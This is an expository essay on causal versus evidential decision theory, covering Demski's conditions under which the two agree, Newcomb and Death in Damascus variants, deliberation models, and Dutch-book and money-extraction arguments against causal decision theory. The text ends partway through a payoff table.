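In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski found precise conditions under which the gap closes. They concern an agent's mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.5 for staying and 0.5 for leaving. The theorem assumes the following.

- **Compatibility.** The agent's probabilities fit the causal diagram that the causal rule uses.
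- **Exploration.** Every action has a positive probability.
- **Self-knowledge.** The agent knows its own mixed strategy when it evaluates its actions.
- **Implementability.** Nothing causes the action directly except the mixed strategy.

Demski includes the first assumption because many thought experiments use a causal diagram for one rule and a set of probabilities for the other, and nobody checks that the two are consistent.

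A small diagram is enough for the proof. A hidden cause L influences both the strategy D and the state S. The strategy determines the probabilities of the action A, and utility depends on A and S. Each variable depends only on its direct causes, so

P(l, s, d, a) = P(l) × P(s | l) × P(d | l) × P(a | d)

The agent knows that its strategy is d. If it also observes that it does a, the probability of s is

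P(s | a, d) = Σ P(l) P(s | l) P(d | l) P(a | d) / Σ P(l) P(d | l) P(a | d)

where both sums run over the values of L. The factor P(a | d) is the same for every value of L, and the exploration assumption makes it positive, so it cancels:

P(s | a, d) = Σ P(l) P(s | l) P(d | l) / Σ P(l) P(d | l) = P(s | d)

If the agent instead sets A to a by intervention, Pearl's procedure removes the factor P(a | d) at the start. Conditioning on d then gives the same fraction. So P(s | a, d) = P(s | do(a), d), and the two expectations of a are equal. The proof still works if the action influences S, because both calculations treat an action's effects the same way.

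If an agent knows its own strategy approximately, its counterfactual and evidential expectations approximately agree. Suppose the agent is sure that its estimate of the logarithm of each action's probability is within 0.01 of the true value. Any two strategies it considers possible then differ by at most 0.02 in the logarithm of each action's probability, so its action can favour one over the other by a factor of at most about 1.02. The agent therefore learns very little about the hidden cause from its action.

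An evidentialist may object that the agent should be evaluating strategies, not actions. Choosing a strategy would be evidence about L, so the counterfactual and evidential expectations would differ at that earlier step. Demski replies that an agent that already knows its strategy gives every other strategy probability zero, so it has no evidential expectations for them. But then the strategy is something the agent finds out about itself, and the evidential rule applies only to the action that follows. Someone who takes one box because they want to be the kind of agent that does so would not accept that description of their choice.

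### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's paper contains a problem that separates the fourth assumption from the third. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if and only if she is in the city where Death is waiting. Death predicts where she will go. Let surviving be worth 10 and dying 0.

Suppose Death can foresee her mixed strategy but not the act that results from it. If she stays with probability 0.9, Death goes to Damascus, and both expectations are 0 for staying and 10 for fleeing, so she has a reason to change her strategy. The only stable strategy gives each city a probability of 0.5. Death can then do no better than toss a coin of his own, and she knows that her act is no evidence about how it lands. Her chance of survival is 50% whether she calculates it by observation or intervention, so both expectations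 are 5 for each city.

Now suppose that Death can foresee the act itself. She still chooses each city with probability 0.5, and she still knows this. If she stays, Death is certainly in Damascus, and if she flees, he is certainly in Aleppo, so the evidential expectation is 0 for both cities. Intervening on her act doesn't change where Death is. He is in each city with probability 0.5, so both counterfactual expectations are 5. The gap formula gives the same difference, 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5.

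The woman knows her strategy equally well in both versions, and each action has a positive probability in both. Only implementability has changed. Now whatever determines which city she goes to also determines where Death waits, so the action has a cause outside the strategy. In the proof, the action's probability would also depend on that cause and would no longer cancel.

An agent that is exactly undecided must still go somewhere, so something, not necessarily a coin, has to break the tie. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes between a Death who can predict a coin toss and one who can predict whatever breaks the tie in an undecided agent. If Death can predict neither, the causal rule requires the agent to be undecided, with an average payoff of 5.

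Demski allows other things to be correlated with the agent's randomness, but only if they are effects of it. On this view, the woman facing the more powerful Death should draw an arrow from her act to his location. Intervening to stay would then put Death in Damascus, and the counterfactual expectation would fall to 0. This restores the agreement, but a physical causalist will say that Death made his appointment yesterday and that the arrow points backwards in time. (Either way, both cities come out equal under each rule. The disagreement matters when someone offers her a bet on her survival.)

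### Why self-knowledge leads to two boxes

Newcomb's problem changes in the same way when the predictor knows no more than the agent does. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's mixed strategy and puts $10 in the large box if the probability of one-boxing is above 0.5. Forced exploration gives every action a probability of at least 0.01.

An agent that knows it will one-box with probability 0.99 can be sure that the large box is full. Its evidential expectations are 10 for taking one box and 11 for taking both, because its rare choice of both is no evidence that the large box is empty. The strategy is unstable, since the agent should take both boxes under the evidential rule. An agent that knows it will two-box with probability 0.99 can be sure that the large box is empty. Its evidential expectations are 0 for one box and 1 for both, so it keeps its strategy. In each case, the counterfactual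 expectations equal the evidential ones.

This predictor is right 99% of the time about an agent with either strategy, far above the 55% accuracy at which the evidential rule began to favour one-boxing in the earlier calculation. But that calculation assumed the predictor was equally accurate whichever action the agent took. Here, all its mistakes occur when the agent departs from its usual choice. One-boxing is good news only if the predictor knows something about the act that the agent does not. If the predictor could also foresee the exploratory choices, the evidential expectations would return to 10 and 1, and the agent would one-box.

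Demski does not welcome the result, because agents who reason like this end up with $1 instead of $10. He concludes that such problems need a solution other than better counterfactuals. One possibility is for the agent to choose a policy from the standpoint it had before it learned anything about its situation.

### Deliberation as learning about oneself

The theorem assumes an agent that already knows its strategy. Eells and Jeffrey thought that deliberation would supply this knowledge, but neither fully explained how. Skyrms provided a model in which an agent that notices it is leaning towards taking only one box gains new evidence about what the large box contains. This evidence changes the agent's expectations, which change its inclination, and the process repeats.

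Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why the model did not lead to agreement. Let q be the agent's current probability of taking both boxes, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the large box is full given one-boxing and given two-boxing. With the small prizes,

edt(one-box) = 10p₁ and edt(two-box) = 1 + 10p₂

so one-boxing looks better as long as p₁ − p₂ is above 0.1. Skyrms assumed that q moves towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential expectation. He also assumed that p₁ − p₂ shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, because an agent that knows what it will do has little left to learn from doing it.

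Suppose that p₁ − p₂ = 3.2 × q × (1 − q), which is 0.8 when q is 0.5. An agent that starts there leans towards one box, and q falls. When q reaches about 0.03, the difference has shrunk to 0.1, the two acts have equal value, and deliberation stops. If q falls any further, two-boxing looks better and q rises again. The agent remains about 97% sure that it will one-box, but never becomes certain. Only an agent that starts with q above about 0.97 becomes certain of two-boxing.

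Huttegger thinks the model stops too early. When the two acts have the same value, the act is still evidence about the box, so the agent has more to learn about its own reasons. In his model, p₁ and p₂ move towards each other for as long as deliberation lasts, and stay equal once they meet. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but once p₁ − p₂ drops below 0.1 it starts to favour two-boxing, and it ends up certain that it will take both boxes. This happens from almost every starting point. The exceptions include an agent that starts with a perfect correlation between act and prediction, as in the Nice Demon case.

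Two-boxing has the higher counterfactual and evidential expectation once p₁ − p₂ is below 0.1, but the two expectations of each action are equal only when p₁ − p₂ is zero.

The model's main assumption is that the correlation disappears as the agent thinks. Huttegger accepts that it may not, for example if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. He says that such an agent doesn't see itself as acting "with integrity", meaning choosing purely from its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. This description is reasonable, but it doesn't make the agent irrational, as he also accepts. So the model gives a condition for convergence that an agent can fail to meet without making a mistake.

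Schwarz likes the general picture but has doubts about the other half of the model. He asks why discovering that an act has a higher expectation should make an agent only very slightly more confident that it will choose that act. He also warns that this kind of deliberation can settle on a worse outcome when it has several possible stopping points.

Khan applied Huttegger's method to a version of Death in Damascus in which fleeing costs 1. Let p₁ and p₂ now be the probabilities that Death is in Aleppo given that the woman stays and given that she flees. Then

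edt(stay) = 10p₁ and edt(flee) = 9 − 10p₂

When deliberation brings p₁ and p₂ to a common value, staying is better if that value is above 0.45, and fleeing is better if it is below. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by 1 whatever the common value is. Which act is better for the woman therefore depends on how deliberation removes the correlation, and Eells's argument doesn't settle this.

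A causalist of the kind James Joyce defends would choose to flee with a specific probability. (Khan gives it as 0.474, although her payoffs and a Death who is right 99% of the time give about 0.45.) Khan concludes that the tickle approach needs more work before it reconciles the two theories. But her result concerns the recommended choice, and the two expectations of each act are still equal whenever p₁ and p₂ are equal.

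### Agents that do not meet the conditions

Lewis accepted that Newcomb problems cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise agents who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act, or whose choices depend on something other than their beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that every decision theory idealises, and that we should compare the best version of each. That is a fair way to compare two theories, but the counterfactual and evidential expectations can still differ for an agent that lacks self-knowledge.

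Demski gives an example of an agent like this. Half the robots in a population like smoking and value it at 10, and the other half value it at −1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot uses its own desires to calculate what to do, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to those desires, so it can learn whether it likes smoking only from what it does.

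Suppose the robots follow the evidential rule and forced exploration makes each one smoke at least 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers smoked much more often than that, smoking would be a sign of being on the list, and they would stop. They would start again if they smoked no more often than the others, because smoking would then be no evidence of being on the list. They settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time, where smoking and abstaining are both worth about −50 to them on the evidential rule. On the causal rule, smoking is worth about −40 and abstaining about −50, so they should smoke. Demski admits that this is a bad design for an agent, but considers it a fair model of how little people know about some of their own values.

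Even an agent that knows its reasons perfectly may accidentally do something other than what it decided. Skyrms notes that if the chosen act has a final probability just below 1, a Newcomb-like correlation can survive deliberation. He credits Bas van Fraassen with a version in which the agent plays against a clone. In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent decides to take both boxes but has a 1% chance of taking one by accident. If the predictor foresees accidents, edt(one-box) is 10, while the physical cdt(one-box) is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the predictor foresees only decisions, both are 0. Brad Armendt's account of deliberation also allows a rational agent to stop deliberating early when it must, and such an agent may act while p₁ and p₂ still differ.

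Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, treats the tickle defence and ratifiability as two ways of conditioning on confounders, and argues that this strategy fails in some ordinary cases that involve no predictors. In these cases the best act has no influence on the outcome the agent wants. Evidential decision theory, he argues, implies that such an act is never the best.

For example, suppose a patient can do nothing, which leaves her with a 60% chance of recovery, or take a harmful drug that lowers it to 40%. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, her overall probability of recovery is 50%, so doing nothing is evidence of recovery. Her overall probability is always an average of the two figures, so doing nothing cannot be better for her recovery than the drug without also being evidence of recovery. Conditioning on a confounder does not change this, because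 the new probabilities average in the same way.

But both expectations favour doing nothing in this example, and by the same amount. The evidential probabilities leave out the reason, which is that the drug interferes with her recovery while doing nothing leaves it alone. Vassend is mainly concerned with how agents infer their probabilities, and he accepts that the theories no longer differ if each side may take its probabilities from any source. His objection therefore does not affect Demski's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given.

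Demski came to regard another case, XOR blackmail, as a counterexample to the spirit of the theorem. A blackmailer who can foresee the agent's response sends a letter demanding money if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying means there are no termites, and refusing means there are. The evidential rule therefore recommends paying to avoid a costly infestation, although paying has no effect on the termites. The agent could restore agreement by drawing an arrow from the payment to the termites, but this is much harder to believe than an arrow from an act to a prediction of it. The case also doesn't fit the kind of diagram the theorem uses, because the letter depends on the agent's response and the response depends on the letter, so the arrows would form a loop.

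Copies cause a related difficulty. Suppose that two identical deterministic agents, far apart and with the same information, play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and a lone cooperator receives 0. Because the copies always do the same thing, an agent that gives each act a probability of 0.5 has evidential expectations of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Its physical counterfactual expectations are 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Implementability seems to require each act to be an effect of the other, which is impossible in a single causal diagram. If the copies instead used separate random numbers and knew their common strategy, neither would see its own act as evidence about the other's, and both rules would recommend defecting.

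Demski replies that his counterfactuals are logical, not physical, much like Yudkowsky and Soares's subjunctive dependence. On this view, an agent with a perfect copy should think of itself as controlling what the copy does. Each copy then draws its own diagram, with an arrow from its own act to the other's, and finds that cooperating is worth 2 on both expectations. The theorem then holds, but the expectations agree because the counterfactual one was changed to match the evidential one, the reverse of what Eells wanted. A causalist who counts only physical influence will not draw that arrow, so for that causalist the two expectations still differ.

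## Can an agent whose expectations differ be made to lose for certain?

An agent with two different expectations for the same act will put two different prices on a bet on the act's outcome. If the agent uses one expectation before it chooses and the other while choosing, a bookmaker could sell it a bet at the higher price and buy the same bet back at the lower one.

A Dutch book, or sure-loss bet, is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together lose whatever happens. Usually the agent's probabilities don't add up. Suppose someone thinks a die has a 0.3 chance of landing on one, a 0.3 chance of landing on two, and only a 0.5 chance of landing on one or the other. A bookmaker sells them a $1 bet on each number for 30 cents, and pays them 50 cents for a $1 bet on "one or two". However the die lands, the payouts cancel and the person loses 10 cents. The Stanford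 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet was fair by the person's own probabilities, so defenders of these arguments attribute the loss to the probabilities.

### Demski's first bet

In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski tried to build a Dutch book from the gap between the two expectations. He used a version of Death in Damascus in which Death foresees where the woman actually goes. She is equally likely to stay or flee, so on the causal rule her chance of survival is 0.5 in either city. As part of her choice, she may pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if she survives. The causal value of this bet is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she takes it. Once she has acted, but before she learns anything more, the bookmaker offers her 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if she survives. By now she is certain that Death is in the city she chose, so she accepts. The two bets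 cancel, so she loses 0.5 whether or not she survives.

She can foresee this, so the bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not she took the first. If she refuses the first bet, she will still accept the second, and when deciding on the first bet she values that prospect at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. If she takes both, she loses only 0.5, so she takes the first bet even though she knows she will end up with that loss.

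A commenter writing as Diffractor objected that this works for Death in Damascus but not for gaps in general. Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 0 or a right path worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray is worth −1,000. The agent would almost never go right unless a ray had disturbed its decision, so edt(right) is about −1,010, while cdt(right) is about −10. To exploit the difference, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, for example by selling it a bet for 1 that pays 12 if it goes right and no ray has hit it. But going right is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1. This gives the agent a good reason to go right, so going right is no longer a sign of a cosmic ray, and the gap disappears.

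Demski answered with bets too small to affect the choice, and moved the first one to before the decision. Suppose a ray hits the agent with probability one in a million, and forced exploration sends the agent right once in a billion times. Before choosing, the agent pays one millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. The bet is worth about two millionths, because a ray makes the agent go right. While choosing, the agent intends to go left, where the bet cannot pay, so it sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth and loses nine tenths of a millionth overall.

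The argument's weak point is the case where a ray hits. The agent then goes right without having chosen to, and unless it has also made the sale, it still holds a bet that pays 2. Demski's later version has the same problem.

### The revised argument

Demski thought his example would generalise, and in *When is CDT Dutch bookable* he asked what assumptions a theorem would need. In 2020 he gave a version that applies to any action a that has positive probability and whose two expectations differ. Let U be the utility from the original problem, excluding any bets.

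1. Just before the choice, the bookmaker offers to sell the agent a bet, B, for a price of 2d. If the agent does a, B pays cdt(a) − U when cdt(a) is the higher of the two expectations, and U − cdt(a) when edt(a) is the higher. If the agent does anything else, B pays nothing.
2. The agent is not yet choosing between the actions, so it values B by its ordinary probabilities. Given that it does a, the expected value of U is edt(a), so B is worth P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| overall. The bookmaker sets 2d below this amount, and the agent buys.
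3. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d. Each action now comes in two versions, one with the sale and one without.
4. When the agent considers doing a, it expects U to be cdt(a), so the expected payment from B is zero. Selling is better by d.
5. When it considers any other action, B pays nothing. Selling is again better by d.
6. The agent therefore sells whichever action it takes. It paid 2d and got d back, so it has lost d.

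In the small version of Newcomb's problem, let a be one-boxing, and suppose the undecided agent gives it a probability of 0.5. Then cdt(a) is 5 and edt(a) is 10, so B pays U − 5 if the agent takes one box. Given that the agent takes one box, the large box is full and B pays 5. B is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 beforehand, so the agent buys it for 2.

While choosing, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the large box being full, whether it takes one box or both. B would pay 5 or −5 with equal probability if the agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. The agent therefore sells B for 1. The table shows its profit or loss from the bets alone.

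| | Keeps B | Sells B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | +3 | −1 |
| Takes both boxes | −2 | −1 |

Keeping the bet would have been a reasonable gamble. The agent's mistake, if it made one, was to sell.

The bookmaker could run the same scheme on two-boxing, where cdt is 6 and edt is 1. That bet pays 6 − U = 5 if the agent takes both boxes. An agent holding both bets is sure to receive 5, because one bet pays if it takes one box and the other pays if it takes both. Yet during the choice it values each bet at zero under either action, so it will sell the pair for 2.

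The gap formula shows how much the bookmaker can win. The gap contains the factor P(not a), so the value of B beforehand is

P(a) × P(not a) × |E(C | not a) − E(C | a)|

where C is, as before, the utility that would result from a. For one-boxing this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If the probability of one-boxing falls to 0.1, the gap grows from 5 to 9, but the bet is worth only 0.9. A very large gap on an action that the agent almost never takes costs it almost nothing. On the traditional view, any sure loss shows irrationality, however small. Demski suggests that an agent with limited computing power need only avoid losing too much, and could reasonably keep large gaps on rare actions for longer.

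### What the bets must leave unchanged

The bookmaker needs action a to have positive probability, because otherwise B is worth nothing at the start and edt(a) may not exist. Demski has a weaker argument for actions with zero probability. The bets must also leave the agent's action probabilities unchanged. Demski splits each action into a version with the sale and a version without, and assumes that their probabilities add up to the original action's probability. He also assumes that the agent does not expect the purchase itself to have bad effects, since a strange enough theory of counterfactuals could imply that buying B would cause a disaster.

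A reader doubted that the probabilities would stay the same, because B pays only if the agent does a, so owning B may change what the agent does. Demski replied that the bookmaker can shrink the stakes to a thousandth, which is too small to affect any choice except an exact tie.

Newcomb's problem shows why the stakes must be small. An agent's counterfactual expectations shift as it becomes more confident about what it will do. Fusco calls this decision dependence, and uses it to defend causal decision theory against Adam Elga's dilemma for the theory under determinism. Suppose an agent that has bought B becomes sure that it will take one box, and therefore that the large box is full. Taking one box and keeping B is worth 10 + 5 = 15, while taking both and selling B is worth 11 + 1 = 12, so the causal rule now favours one-boxing. After subtracting the price of B, the agent finishes with 13.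 Without the bets, it would have taken both boxes, as the predictor would have foreseen, and finished with 1. If it had bought B but become sure of taking both boxes, it would have sold B at a loss of 1.

At a thousandth of the stakes, the extra dollar in the small box is worth more than anything B can pay. The causal rule then always favours taking both boxes and selling. So Demski's reply succeeds here, although the assumption it protects is substantial.

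The trap must also work on an agent that foresees it. If the agent knows that it will sell B at a loss, it should not buy B in the first place. The bookmaker can prevent this, as in the first version, by making the second offer unconditional. During the choice, he will pay 1 for a promise to hand over whatever B would pay, whether or not the agent owns B. The agent knows that it will accept, and beforehand it values this later deal at 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If it buys B for 2, B covers the promise and the agent loses exactly 1 overall. It therefore buys B, since a certain loss of 1 is better than an expected loss of 1.5.

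Finally, the agent must value B by its ordinary probabilities before the choice and by counterfactual expectations during it. A causalist has little reason to object to the earlier valuation, because buying B has no influence on the prediction or the later choice, so the causal rule treats that choice as one more uncertain event. One commenter objected to the later valuation, understanding causal decision theory as a rule for making choices, not for forming beliefs. On this view, an agent never believes that one-boxing would leave it with an even chance of $10, but only chooses as if it did. That may be true, but Demski needs a claim only about what the agent does, and selling B is part of the choice.

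### Does the agent know what it will do?

A bet is not a proper Dutch book if the bookmaker wins by knowing something the agent does not. Here the bookmaker needs to know only cdt(a), edt(a) and the probability of a, which the agent also knows, and does not need to know what the agent will choose.

A causalist might say instead that, between the two offers, the agent learns which action it will take and reasonably changes its mind about B. Demski replies that considering an action is not the same as learning that one will take it, and that even real learning would not excuse the agent. People often sell a bet after bad news, but an agent that can tell in advance that it will sell no matter what it learns should not have bought. This reply works as long as the agent would sell under every action, which is what the argument is meant to prove.

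A more damaging objection is that a rational agent can work out its own choice. It knows its expectations and its decision rule, so it should give probability 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest. Bets on the rejected actions are then worth nothing to it, and its two expectations for the chosen action are equal anyway. Demski accepts that his argument does not apply to such an agent, which can therefore keep a difference between its two expectations, though he thinks it is rarely right to do so.

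He keeps the argument for two reasons. First, real agents seldom know for certain what they will do, partly because they have not finished calculating. Second, causalists want their theory to advise imperfect agents. For example, they use the smoking problem as a test, even though it is hard to see how an agent that follows either rule could end up in it. If the theory must give good advice to agents that are unsure of their actions, it should not advise them to accept a sure loss.

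Both points are fair, but they limit the conclusion to uncertain agents, and the source of the uncertainty matters. Alex Mennen considered an agent that is uncertain only because of forced exploration. Suppose the earlier agent, which decides on both boxes but takes only one 1% of the time, does so because of exploration that the predictor foresees. As before, cdt(one-box) is 0.1 and edt(one-box) is 10. The bet pays 9.9 if the agent takes one box, so it is worth 0.099 beforehand. Suppose the bookmaker sells it for 0.08 and offers to buy it back for 0.04.

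In 99% of cases, the agent takes both boxes, sells the bet and loses 0.04. In the other 1%, exploration makes it take one box without giving it a chance to sell, and it gains 9.9 − 0.08 = 9.82. Its average profit is about 0.06. If it could decide separately whether to sell the bet in the exploratory cases, it would keep the bet, because the figure of 0.1 describes what would happen if it decided to take one box, and in these cases it has decided to take both.

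Demski answers that the agent is not Dutch-booked, but that causal decision theory still recommends a Dutch book to it, because the theory ranks each action with the sale above the same action without the sale. His claim is now about the quality of the theory's advice rather than what happens to the agent. Mennen's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that such an agent must lose, and it applies equally to the cosmic-ray bet.

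Mennen also describes an agent that is uncertain about what it will do only because it expects news before it acts. When the time comes, it knows what it will do, and its counterfactual expectations may no longer match the figure in the bet, so it need not sell. If the bet refers to its later expectations instead, the agent can foresee that the bet will never be worth anything, so it refuses to buy.

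The remaining agents are unsure of their choice because they can't fully predict the result of their own reasoning. Demski models them as logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical and empirical claims so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them without limit. In 2020 he conjectured that, for such an agent facing a long series of decisions, the counterfactual and evidential expectations of an action will converge if the action's probability stays above some fixed positive level. He did not present this as a result of the betting argument.

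### Paying to avoid one's own choice

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an argument that works even if the agent becomes certain of its choice. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

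If the buyer takes a box, the probability that it contains money is 0.25. The evidential expectation of buying a box is therefore 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he should buy nothing under the evidential rule.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would take neither box, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain money. Buying that box has a counterfactual expectation of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so under the causal rule he should buy. Once he has paid, he thinks his box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

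This is a loss only on average, and the two sides disagree about which average matters. To make the loss certain, the seller could offer a refund for a small fee, but a buyer who foresaw that he would ask for the refund might not buy at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an offer before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. He knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday, though perhaps not which one, and on Monday he values that purchase at −$0.25, as an outsider would. He therefore pays and loses $0.20 for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

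Suppose the buyer tried to escape by becoming certain that he would take box 1. He would then be 75% confident that box 1 was empty and box 2 was full, so under the causal rule he should take box 2. No choice is ratifiable, including buying nothing. Demski notices the same problem in Death in Damascus, where a causalist who insists that agents know what they will do must give up the causal theory's usual treatment of the case.

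Demski's argument applies to any gap between the two expectations of an action that has positive probability, even a gap that does not affect the choice. The two-box offer works only in a special kind of problem, but there the gap does change the choice, and the buyer loses without forced exploration. Demski wants the two expectations to agree and does not think his argument favours the evidential rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue against two-boxing itself, and they call the offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory.

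The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the causalist objection that no one could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The better box then has a counterfactual expectation of at least $0.05, while its evidential expectation is 0.45 × 2.10 − 1, or about −$0.06. People are roughly this predictable when they play rock-paper-scissors, and if the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

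A buyer can avoid the expected loss by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. The seller is then right only half the time, and with $3 in the boxes the buyer gains $0.50 on average. Likewise, the woman in Damascus had no gap between her two expectations when Death could not predict her act. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the causal rule never strictly prefers tossing a coin, so some agents who follow it will break ties predictably. They also describe a seller who can see whether the buyer is randomising and empties the boxes if he is. Tossing a coin would then cause a loss, so a causal buyer makes a predictable choice and loses as before.

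Other repairs change the theory. For example, the buyer could follow the policy he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but this doesn't help him if the sale on Tuesday is the only decision he faces. Following such a policy also makes his choice depend on irrelevant details. A causalist who follows the policy he would have chosen at his first decision will take one box in Newcomb's problem if he first decides whether to eat a peppermint and the predictor examines him only afterwards, but he will take both boxes if there is no peppermint decision.

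A more promising idea is to give the buyer several probability distributions, with each box probably empty under some of them, and have him judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He then buys nothing and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, makes a related proposal for a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that closely resembles the two-box offer. He argues that causal decision theory recommends the risky option there only if the agent is neutral about risk, so causalists can either become risk-averse or reject the intuition that the agent should play safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so Solomon's causalist can blame that stipulation for the trouble. However, risk aversion only changes what an agent does with its expectations, and the counterfactual and evidential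 expectations of a box can still differ.

### Is this only dynamic inconsistency?

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it can foresee that it will later make a different choice from the one it now wants itself to make. Causal and evidential decision theory both allow this. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay before the prediction to commit itself to one-boxing, but after the prediction it takes both boxes. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential agent would pay for the same commitment before looking, but would take both boxes after seeing what they contain. Few philosophers think that either example refutes a theory, so a causalist may wonder why a Dutch book should count more heavily against one.

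Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that, between the two points of view in these examples, the causal agent loses its influence over the prediction and the evidential agent sees the money. In their own case, the prediction is already made on Monday and the buyer learns nothing relevant before Tuesday. The only change is that a future choice has become a present one.

Demski adds that the evidential rule is consistent in a large class of problems, where payoffs depend on the actions the agent takes and not on what it would have done in other circumstances. If the possible courses of events are drawn as a tree, a choice in these problems affects only what follows from its own branch. Its contribution to the agent's expected utility at the start is therefore its evidential expectation at the time of choice, multiplied by the probability of reaching that branch. Multiplying by a constant does not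 change which choice is best, so the earlier and later selves agree. Newcomb's problem belongs to this class, but the transparent version and XOR blackmail do not. A causalist can give a similar proof by asking whether the earlier self would want to intervene directly on the later act. In Newcomb's problem it would not, because the intervention wouldn't change the prediction. But the same agent would gladly pay to commit itself in advance, which is why Demski finds the evidential version more convincing.

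Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, made the charge of inconsistency in a different form in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Two-boxers say that one should never choose an act if one knows that a particular alternative would turn out better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, where causal decision theory violates it. Schwarz retells his example in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The small box is empty, and the large one contains $100 if an almost infallible predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

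| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

By the time it bets, the agent will think the prediction is accurate, so it will follow either the first or the third row. But the fourth row is better than the first whatever the prediction was, and the second row is better than the third.

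Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, yet each did the best they could. Similarly, an agent that takes one box may know that taking both and then betting on an inaccurate prediction would pay more, but it can't bring about that combination, because it knows how it will bet. This is a good defence of Ahmed's agent, which on Schwarz's preferred version of the theory takes one box and expects to leave with $125.

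Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses another of Ahmed's examples, this one with a sure loss. The agent may press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and pays $1 otherwise. Afterwards the agent is offered a bet, which it will take, that wins $0.50 if the prediction was accurate and loses $1.50 if it was not. If the agent presses, it loses $0.50 in total whatever the prediction was. If it does not press, it gains $0.50 or loses $1.50. By the causal rule, an agent that thinks the predictor probably foresaw pressing should press and accept the certain loss.

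Schwarz answers that this opinion should not survive deliberation. Being sure of pressing is stable and loses $0.50, being sure of not pressing is stable and gains $0.50, and perfect indecision is stable and averages zero. A causalist who requires the best stable state will not press and so never suffers the sure loss, but one who permits any stable state seems to permit that loss. Schwarz suspects that pressing may not really be stable, however. An agent sure it was predicted to press might still believe that if it did not press, and so turn down the bet. It would then break even instead of losing $0.50.

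The buyer's defence is weaker in the two-box case, where no act is stable. He can correctly say that paying $0.20 on Monday is sensible for someone who cannot control what he does on Tuesday. His defence then depends entirely on Tuesday's purchase, which he defends by citing a counterfactual expectation of at least $0.50. Yet on Monday, with the same information about the boxes, he was willing to pay to prevent that purchase.

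### Where the evidential agent does worse

The evidential rule also does badly in some cases. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game between a person, Chooser, and a Demon who is excellent at predicting strategies. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands and publicly announces "Up" or "Down". The Demon, who hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. He has already predicted Chooser's strategy, meaning what Chooser would announce for each result. If the strategy is to announce the same thing for both results, or if the announcement surprises him, he guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are as follows.

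| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

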